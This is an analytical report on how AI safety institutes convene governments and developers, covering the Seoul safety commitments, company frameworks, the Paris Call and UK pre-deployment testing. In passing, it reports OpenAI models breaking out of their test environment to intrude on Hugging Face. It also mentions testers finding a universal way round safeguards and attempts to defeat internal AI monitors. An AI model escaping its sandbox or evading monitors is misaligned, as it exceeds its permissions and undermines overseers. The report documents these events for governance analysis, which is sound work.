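# How AI safety institutes bring governments, developers, experts and users together, and what has come of it

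## What AI safety institutes are and why they bring the parties together

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that evaluates advanced artificial intelligence and advises government about it, usually without any power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and about a dozen governments now have one or have promised one. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A small number of private companies build these models, and an institute that cannot compel a company to show it a model has to ask. Much of its work is therefore convening, which means bringing governments, companies, researchers and members of the public together for a stated purpose, under rules it sets as host.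 It is easy to confirm that these meetings take place, but much harder to establish whether they change how companies build and release AI.

### A technical body without a regulator's powers

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and finds that they share much the same design. Each is part of government and built around technical specialists. Each is responsible only for the safety of advanced AI, and other departments handle the rest of AI policy. None can regulate. Araujo and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, because a small expert body that enforces no rules can move quickly and avoid much political conflict.

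The British government gave its institute no enforcement powers. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), also says that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not be responsible for any decision to release a model, and that its tests would not aim to certify any system as safe.

Araujo and colleagues sort the work into research, standards and cooperation, all of which involve evaluation. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them. Research produces the tests. Standards work turns them into guidelines that others can repeat, such as the draft on managing misuse risk that the American institute published in July 2024. Through cooperation, governments, companies and researchers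 share findings and methods. The balance between the three varies widely by country. By autumn 2024 only the British institute had published substantial work on concrete evaluations. It had around £100 million in funding, while its American counterpart had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Japan's institute had ruled out doing its own research and development and planned to draw on what the others produced.

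The weak point of the design is its dependence on access to companies' models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, praise the British institute's record but warn that its way of working depends on seeing models before release, that it relies on the companies' goodwill for this, and that the arrangement has come under threat. Goodwill may not fully explain the access it has had. Araujo and colleagues think that government status probably helped the institutes to negotiate, since a company that refuses a voluntary request has reason to expect regulation, but they do not demonstrate this.

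The EU AI Office does much of what an institute does and represents the EU among the institutes, but it also enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn from the market, and fine its provider up to 3% of global annual turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers over frontier AI that any government has claimed. Yet the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool of choice, and keeps the powers for cases where dialogue falls short. So the office, like the institutes, spends time talking with developers, but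 both sides know it can use these powers if the talks fail.

| Jurisdiction | Founded | Host body | Legal powers over developers | Name in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (at founding) | None | AI Security Institute |
| United States | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | None; voluntary agreements | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
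| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | AI Safety Institute |
| European Union | 2024 | European Commission | Information, model access, fines, withdrawal of models | AI Office |
| Singapore | June 2022 as the Digital Trust Centre; safety institute since May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | None | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None | Canadian AI Safety Institute |

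South Korea opened an institute in November 2024 and France in January 2025. India announced one in January 2025 and Australia in November 2025.

The two oldest institutes have changed their names. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Observers took this as a sign that it would drop subjects such as algorithmic bias, which the founding paper had listed among its evaluation priorities. The AI Security Institute (2026) still used that name when it wrote to the prime minister on 29 November. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in October 2026. It has remained the same body within NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards.

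The US institute's job has changed along with its name. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government and also assigns it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The center is therefore an advocate for some of the parties it brings together. Its place in government may also be changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

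### What each party holds, and what it risks

In the founding paper for its AI safety institute, the UK government described "large insight gaps" between industry, governments, academia and the public. Each of these groups knows something about advanced AI that the others need.

The developers that train AI models control them and hold most of the knowledge about them. According to the British government, most evaluations of the most advanced systems in 2023 took place inside the leading companies, and no outsider could verify the results. Governments can still be among the last to learn about incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that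 the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

A developer that opens up to an institute can get tests that it could not run alone. It may also get a lawful way to share information with its rivals. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what firms can tell one another, and the UK government proposed that its institute could pass information between them as a "trusted intermediary". The developer has to weigh these benefits against the extra work and the risk that a trade secret leaks. Araujo and colleagues point out that the risk of a leak grows when institutes in several countries pool the information they receive.

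How much a developer contributes also depends on the kind of access it grants, as Variengien and Martinet's *AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains. Access through a company's ordinary programming interface lets a tester send questions and read the answers, while "white-box" access lets the tester examine the model's internal workings. A tester may see the model before the company has tuned its behaviour, or only afterwards, and tests of the two versions can give different impressions of what the model can do. A company can therefore truthfully announce that an institute tested its model even if it gave the institute only limited access.

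Governments contribute authority and secret knowledge. The UK government argued that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, checking whether a chatbot's advice on a nerve agent would work requires someone who understands nerve agents and has permission to discuss them. The institute does not always hold that knowledge itself. In the US, NIST has CAISI lead unclassified evaluations and coordinate with the defence department and the intelligence agencies.

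In return, a government gets warning of developments in AI. On 30 November 2026, the day after the date on the institute's letter, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. Zhang (2026), in *英国首相宣布设立人工智能内阁委员会*, reported Burnham's explanation that talks with the institute and the heads of several AI companies had convinced him that AI research might be nearing a stage with little or no human involvement. But a government that learns about AI mainly from the companies may come to see the subject as they do. The extreme form of this is called capture, where a public body comes to serve the industry it deals with. Araujo and colleagues also record a milder worry, that a comfortable voluntary relationship may weaken the desire to regulate.

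Independent experts have the methods for evaluating AI safety. Companies and a few non-profit research groups began to build the field in late 2022 and early 2023, before any institute existed, but the outside evaluators struggled to keep pace with industry. An institute can offer them access to models and to officials who will act on their results. The EU has made this arrangement formal. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts that supports enforcement. Experts risk lending their reputation to a process that somebody else controls. For instance, a researcher who tests a model under a confidentiality agreement may learn of a problem and be unable to publish it.

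Deployers and end users encounter AI after its release. Deployers are organisations that build a model into their own product or work, such as a hospital or a bank, and end users are the people who use the product or feel its effects. Both groups know how a system behaves in everyday use, which laboratory tests may miss. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose criticism Araujo and colleagues summarise, argue that evaluating a model in isolation cannot reveal its effects in all the settings where people use it. Deployers want documentation and repairs from their suppliers, and users want someone to deal with their complaints, but both may hesitate to report problems. A firm that reports a fault in a model is often reporting a fault in its own product, and may depend on the company it accuses. The European Commission has opened separate channels for public complaints, for whistleblowers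 and for firms that build on other companies' models, and it promises to keep their reports confidential.

### Four kinds of exchange

In a consultation, the host writes a draft, others comment, and the host decides what to change. CAISI did this with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. The same body, under its new name, has a draft open for comment until 22 February 2027. NIST lists it as a guide to evaluating "uplift", roughly the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

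In joint technical work, people from different organisations study the same problem, often using the same model. One form is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before release. Anthropic, for example, let the British institute evaluate Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in 2024, and the American institute received the results.

Negotiating a text works differently, because every party has to be able to sign the result and any of them can hold out over a phrase. Ten countries and the EU negotiated the Seoul Declaration of May 2024 in this way, agreeing to link their institutes in a network.

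Unlike an opinion poll, public deliberation gives ordinary people evidence and time to debate before they give their views. The UK government suggested something similar in 2023, when it said the institute might build platforms for collective input into how companies train models and assess their risks.

Outsiders can learn more about some kinds of exchange than others. After a consultation, they can compare the draft with the final version, and read the public comments if the host publishes them. A negotiated text is public, but the negotiations behind it rarely are. The only public record of joint testing may be a sentence in a company's release notes, even when the testing led to a real fix.

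### Output, adoption and added effect

Bringing the parties together can succeed in three senses. *Output* means that the effort produced something, such as a declaration, a guideline or a piece of testing software. *Adoption* means that companies then acted on what it produced. *Added effect* is the part of the companies' action that would not have happened without the effort. People who report on these efforts often treat output as if it showed added effect.

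In an invented case, a developer's safety team drafts a policy in October on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do if it finds them. The following May, the company's chief executive signs a pledge at a summit to publish such a policy, and the company publishes it in June. The pledge is the summit's output. Adoption also looks good, provided that staff actually run the tests and follow the policy. The case for added effect is weaker because the policy was drafted seven months before the pledge, though the summit may have brought publication forward or changed the text. If the pledge required a promise to halt work on a dangerous model, and that promise is in the June version but not the October draft, then that clause is a fair candidate for added effect, but the rest of the policy is not. An outsider who sees only the May and June dates would credit the summit with the whole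 policy.

Real cases are harder to judge because the company normally keeps the October draft private. Closed meetings rarely produce public minutes, and the attendees are not neutral. The host wants to have achieved something and the company wants to look responsive to government, so both have a reason to agree that the meeting mattered.

Companies also face several pressures at once. For example, a developer selling in Europe that tightened its testing in July 2026 would have been under legal duties since August 2025, and would probably have signed the EU's code of practice, as most of the relevant providers had. It may also have been in regular dialogue with the AI Office and facing questions from customers and insurers. Fines would become possible within weeks, and OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's platform. Any of these could explain the tighter testing. There are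 also few developers to compare it with, since most of the leading ones take part in the same processes.

The most persuasive evidence that outside testing makes a difference is a specific flaw that the testers found, the company had missed, and the company fixed before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment evaluations. Finding each of these may have made a difference, but the count does not show how many the companies fixed or how many their own staff would soon have found.

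## The Seoul commitments: summit pledges and company safety frameworks

In the autumn of 2023 the British government asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On 27 October it issued a guide to what such a policy could contain. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes nine practices, including outside testing, protection against theft of a model and labels for AI-generated material. Many leading companies had already promised six of the nine in July 2023. The government left each company to decide which practices applied to it.

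One item on the list, responsible capability scaling, became the core of what followed. Under this approach, a developer decides in advance which findings would show that a model is too dangerous for its current protections. It names the extra protections it would then need and prepares to pause if they are not ready. The government wanted thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them. The idea came from outside government. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in 2023, and the first company policy of this kind, Anthropic's, followed that September.

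At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU signed a general declaration. A smaller group of ten countries, the EU and nine companies endorsed a statement on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They agreed that frontier models need testing before and after release, and that governments have a growing role in ensuring that outsiders do some of it. The statement gives no date and names no model that a company would hand over. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, as of late April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed to give the UK institute early access had yet to do so.

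### What the companies signed at Seoul

At the next summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific pledge. They signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the following summit, in France in February 2025. Seven of them had not joined the Bletchley statement: Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, a Chinese developer.

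AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the commitments. Each company promised to assess a model's risks before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe the protections meant to keep risk below them. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue developing or deploying it only if it judged that its protections kept the remaining risk below the threshold. If no protection could do that, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

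The companies set the thresholds themselves. They agreed to take input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", and to publish how they were carrying out the commitments unless doing so would increase risk or give away too much commercial information. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the French summit.

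On 21 and 22 November 2024, less than three months before the deadline, UK AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held an invitation-only conference in San Francisco on how to carry out the commitments. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* says developers were to present details of their frameworks and work through them with researchers, including how to set thresholds and what to test for. The government also asked attendees to suggest topics beforehand, including existing proposals for safety plans.

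Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit. MLex (2025) reported that they were Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. That brought the total to twenty signatories.

### Twelve policies from twenty signatories

METR counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung are partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI.

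The same six names were on METR's list in March 2025, so the total did not move for the rest of that year.

For 2026 there is only a partial count. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Seven of the nine are Seoul signatories. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had frameworks, while Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none sixteen months after the deadline. The index does not cover the other thirteen signatories, so METR's count of twelve is the latest figure for the whole group and may be out of date.

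A company's safety policy may differ from the one the signatories described in Seoul. METR checked the twelve policies for common elements, several of which closely match the Seoul commitments.

| Promise at Seoul | Element METR looked for | Policies with it, of 12 | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Protections against misuse | Deployment mitigations | 12 | None |
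| Security for unreleased models | Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| No deployment above the threshold | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| No development above the threshold | Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Internal accountability | Accountability | 12 | None |

Only six of the twenty signatories had put the central promise of the Seoul text into their own policies, judged by whether a policy contains thresholds and both stopping rules. They were Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

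### How specific the policies are

Most of the policies work in roughly the same way. The developer picks a few ways AI could cause a catastrophe, most often through biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. For each, it describes an ability that would make the danger real, tests models for that ability, and bases its protections on the results. OpenAI's policy, for example, has two levels. At the High level, a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI will not release it without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical level, a model could, for instance, help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, and the safeguards must also be in place during development.

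These thresholds describe abilities because abilities are easier to measure than risk, according to the *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. The brief concedes that a threshold based on ability alone may miss how people will use a system after its release.

Observers could easily disagree about when help to a novice becomes "meaningful", so the policies mostly fall short of the standard that the British government suggested in October 2023. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

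The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so low scores against nuclear-industry practice are no surprise in a field this young. The companies also fell short of one another's best practice, which is harder to excuse. A company that adopted the best of the twelve's existing clauses on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where established practice from other industries is easiest to copy. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Most policies defined how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on that criterion. But for the most serious decisions, such as pausing development, Stelling and colleagues found wording like "may consider", which lets a company comply without acting.

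SaferAI also helped to write G42's policy, which came third.

### Early movers and deadline publishers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety plans when they signed at Seoul, so the pledge cannot have caused those plans. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum at the time, complained that discussion stopped at the fact that these three had plans and other companies did not. If anything, the companies influenced the government. Anthropic's policy was public before the British government published its list of safety practices, and the government wrote that some developers were already using some of them.

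The timing suggests that the pledge prompted the other nine to publish. The second update of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of experts, found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). If the total was twelve, at most five companies had one at the start of the year. METR had already counted twelve in March, so at least seven published in the first three months of 2025, around the pledge's February deadline. METR found no additional companies with frameworks between March and December.

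European law is a possible but weaker explanation. Legal duties for developers under the AI Act were due in August 2025, and any company selling in Europe could see that it would need such a document. But that deadline would more naturally have produced a cluster of policies in the summer. Nor does European law explain why Mistral, a French company with every reason to prepare for it, published no policy.

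Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the pledge, and neither published a safety framework. This adds only weak evidence that the pledge had an effect, because it covers just two companies and because those willing to sign were probably more willing to publish in the first place. There is still a fairly strong case that the Seoul deadline caused several companies to publish a framework, or at least to publish it when they did. The separate effect of the San Francisco conference is harder to establish, because it fell in the weeks when the companies would have been drafting anyway.

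In SaferAI's scores for the companies' safety policies, the three early movers average 29% and the other nine average 16%. The gap would make sense if companies that had thought about the problem for longer wrote fuller documents, while some of the others wrote just enough to meet the deadline. However, Google DeepMind, one of the early movers, scored 20%, below Meta and G42. The early movers had also had time to revise their policies. By the time of the assessment, Anthropic was on version 2.2 and OpenAI on version 2.

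### Whether companies kept their word

Soon after the deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked whether the sixteen original signatories had met each part of the commitments. It announced that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not done everything they promised (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025).

xAI gives the clearest case of a company departing from its own policy. It had committed to share the results of its evaluations, Stelling and colleagues write, but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results. The draft of xAI's policy had also set specific thresholds of capability. Grok 4 exceeded them in tests of cyber skills, and the final version of the policy, in August 2025, no longer contained them.

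Such cases are hard for outsiders to find, because SaferAI and METR can read what companies publish but cannot see whether their staff do more or less than that. Revisions to the frameworks are public, however, and the most important ones concern the promise to stop.

In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy. It had previously promised to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that under the new version it would only consider a pause, and would take its competitors' actions into account. They found similar changes at other companies. OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta had also retreated. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

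The Seoul text contains no exception for competition, but it lets signatories change their approach if they publish their reasons. This permission covers all eight paragraphs of detailed commitments, including the promise not to develop or deploy. A company can therefore weaken that promise, explain why, and argue that it has kept to the text. Stelling and colleagues looked for such explanations when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their policies in 2025, and found that some commitments had been weakened without clear justification.

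Other parts of the policies grew stronger over the same period. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and the use of models inside the company. Meta added detail on how it identifies risks. Anthropic committed to outside audits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic a C+ for safety frameworks in December 2025, and by July 2026 the grade had risen to B-, despite the retreat on pausing. Meta rose from D+ to C-, OpenAI stayed at C+, and the grades for Google DeepMind and xAI fell. The institute noted that the companies made these updates as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached, so the Seoul pledge deserves less credit for them than for the first round of publication.

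### From Seoul to the Paris Call

Governments continued to use pledges. On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 heads of government, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. Several of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which lists the Seoul commitments among the earlier work that led to it.

The list of signatories grew almost at once. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four research and civil society groups, including SaferAI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out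 one of the companies, Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification" among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian copy does not.

The absences matter more. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Of the twenty companies behind the Seoul commitments, only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are on either list.

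In some respects the Paris signatories went further than those at Seoul. Developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. All the parties agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agreed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, though this commitment has little effect in countries without such standards.

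The Paris Call is weaker on the central question. A developer that signed it must be able to shut a model down, but has not said what finding would make it do so. Signatories support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and none of the commitments has a deadline. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. Ministers had hoped to have such limits ready by February 2025, but twenty-one months later the signatories were still promising to establish a common framework.

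### The argument over voluntary pledges

Supporters of pledges can point out that companies from the United States, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the same text at Seoul, which no single regulator could have imposed on all of them. The forum post of May 2024 welcomed the Chinese, French and Emirati signatures for this reason. Outsiders can also assess policies once they are published. SaferAI could calculate its 54% figure only because the twelve documents were public, and a company that calls a safeguard impractical now has to explain why a competitor has already promised it.

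The main objection is that companies face few consequences for breaking a pledge. Six signatories missed the deadline and still had no policy ten months later, and Mistral went on to sign the Paris Call. Jimmy Pham, in the Midas Project's announcement, said that governments and civil society should not let companies benefit from the reputation a promise brings while failing to keep it. Holding companies to their promises requires someone to read the policies, and the forum post's author doubted that many people did. The author called the commitments nearly the best possible, but said hardly anyone checked whether companies followed their own documents.

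Competition is a harder problem, because a company that pauses alone may lose ground to a less careful one. That is a serious argument for making a pause depend on what others do, but if every company does this, none of them has to stop first. A joint pledge ought to help, since each signatory can see that its rivals have accepted the same limit. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these positions all depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that others could verify. Twenty companies had already promised at Seoul to halt if they could not make a model safe enough, but they had set no common threshold and nobody was responsible for checking.

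Legislators have since given companies' voluntary safety frameworks some of the legal weight they lacked in 2024. The EU's code of practice asks its signatories for a framework, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write one, publish it and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but say it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Because vague promises are harder to break, these rules also give companies a reason to write "may consider" where they might once have written "will".

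## The UK institute's testing talks with developers

A safety framework describes how a developer plans to handle a dangerous model, while pre-deployment testing lets outsiders examine the model itself. Each test by UK AISI begins with a request and ends with findings that the developer may act on or ignore. The testing itself depends largely on how much UK AISI and the developer tell each other.

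The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release, according to a progress report listed in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, although most of the developers that had promised early access were slow to give it.

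### How a test runs

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes the procedure. The institute picks models that it expects to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide. Staff design the tests and draft the report before they receive the model, which saves time when a release is close and prevents them from changing the questions to fit the results.

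The institute asks for both the version of the model that the company intends to release, which is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a "helpful only" version without that training. Testers cannot tell from a refusal whether the model can produce the answer, so they need the second version to measure what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed. For the same reason, they ask to switch other safeguards on and off and to train the model further on particular tasks.

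Before and during the test, the institute's staff talk regularly with the people at the company who know the model best. The company explains what it has seen the model do, how to get the best performance from it, which safeguards it plans and what its own tests found. Without this help, a poor score is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out.

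How far the testing goes depends on the early results. The institute described three levels, which it called an ideal it was still working towards.

| Level | Method | When the institute uses it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | To spot possible concerns quickly | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored efforts to bring out abilities and get round safeguards, with some expert probing | When light tests suggest a worrying gain over earlier models | One to two weeks |
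| Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes with studies of human users | After a large jump in ability or a worrying standard test | Several weeks |

In an automated test, a model might answer hundreds of chemistry questions while a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by experts. A study of human users is slower. It measures how well people do a task with the model's help, compared with using existing tools such as an internet search. The researchers have to choose a task that is harmless but still informative about misuse.

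A company that hands over its model two weeks before launch effectively rules out the elevated level. To gain time, the institute considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model, but nobody had worked out how similar the proxy would need to be to the launched model.

Each side also withholds information from the other. The institute gives every company and test a code name and restricts the details to staff who need them. It wants guarantees that companies will not log its test questions, and it does not tell them its full method. In 2024 it was still deciding how to tell a developer about a finding with implications for national security.

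The institute aims to report its findings to the developer before release. The developer can then strengthen a safeguard, postpone the launch or go ahead unchanged. The public may see much less of the findings than the developer does.

Some of these relationships rest on written agreements. The institute signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards. These agreements give both sides a routine, but they do not give the institute a legal right of access.

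### Joint tests in 2024 and a warning in 2026

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and share their findings and model access. That autumn they jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they did the same with OpenAI's o1.

The institutes published their results on Claude on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and on o1 on 18 December, about two weeks after its release. This was too late for outsiders to use the findings to argue about whether or how the companies should release the models.

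The test of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 had a more visible result. The law firm Wiggin reports that Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it could find weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. A few selected users received it, including the AI Security Institute. In the institute's "capture the flag" exercises, where a model has to find hidden text in a target computer, its performance continued the earlier trend of improvement. In simulations of multi-step cyberattacks, the improvement was significant. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish.

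On 15 April two ministers wrote to warn business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). Their letter used the institute's private test to publicly warn companies that had no part in it, citing the finding that Mythos was far more capable at cyberattacks than any earlier model.

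Anthropic seems to have restricted Mythos before the institute tested it, so the test probably does not explain the restriction. The test's effect on the government is much clearer. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that very few organisations besides the institute had been able to examine Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before their release, and that the institute had used this access to identify risks in advance (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

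### Findings that changed a safeguard

In September 2025 the AI Security Institute published an account of its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. Anthropic said that British and American government testers had found a way round its safeguards that worked across many kinds of request. The company redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that example. OpenAI said that the British institute's reports on its protections against biological misuse had led to engineering changes.

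These cases are fairly strong evidence that outside testing makes a difference, but they rest on the companies' own accounts, and each company had an interest in appearing responsive. Still, Anthropic was probably not just being courteous to a government partner, since redesigning a safeguard takes far more work than thanking someone for a report.

Evidence of the wider effect comes mostly from the government itself. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the institute's findings feed into daily contact with companies and strengthen safeguards "in real systems". The passage does not say how many safeguards companies changed.

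Testing now covers more than the models themselves. In July 2026 the institute described early lessons from attempts to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use internally to watch their AI systems. Allowing this requires more trust than an ordinary model test, because the company exposes its defences as well as its product.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

The Trump administration had already shown that it could interrupt foreign access to American models when it cut off access to Fable. Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that the cutoff had alarmed AI specialists outside the United States.

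In September Anthropic twice declined to submit a model to the institute, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In the House of Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

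On 22 September Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports that the aim was a common set of global principles and standards that would secure "transparency and access".

Two days later, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies".

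Politico reported that the companies did not object, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). After the request, Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Kommersant adds that President Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, and that American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted this as a softer stance on international safety work. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called it a big win for Britain, but expected a fight over the government's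 plans to call for international regulation.

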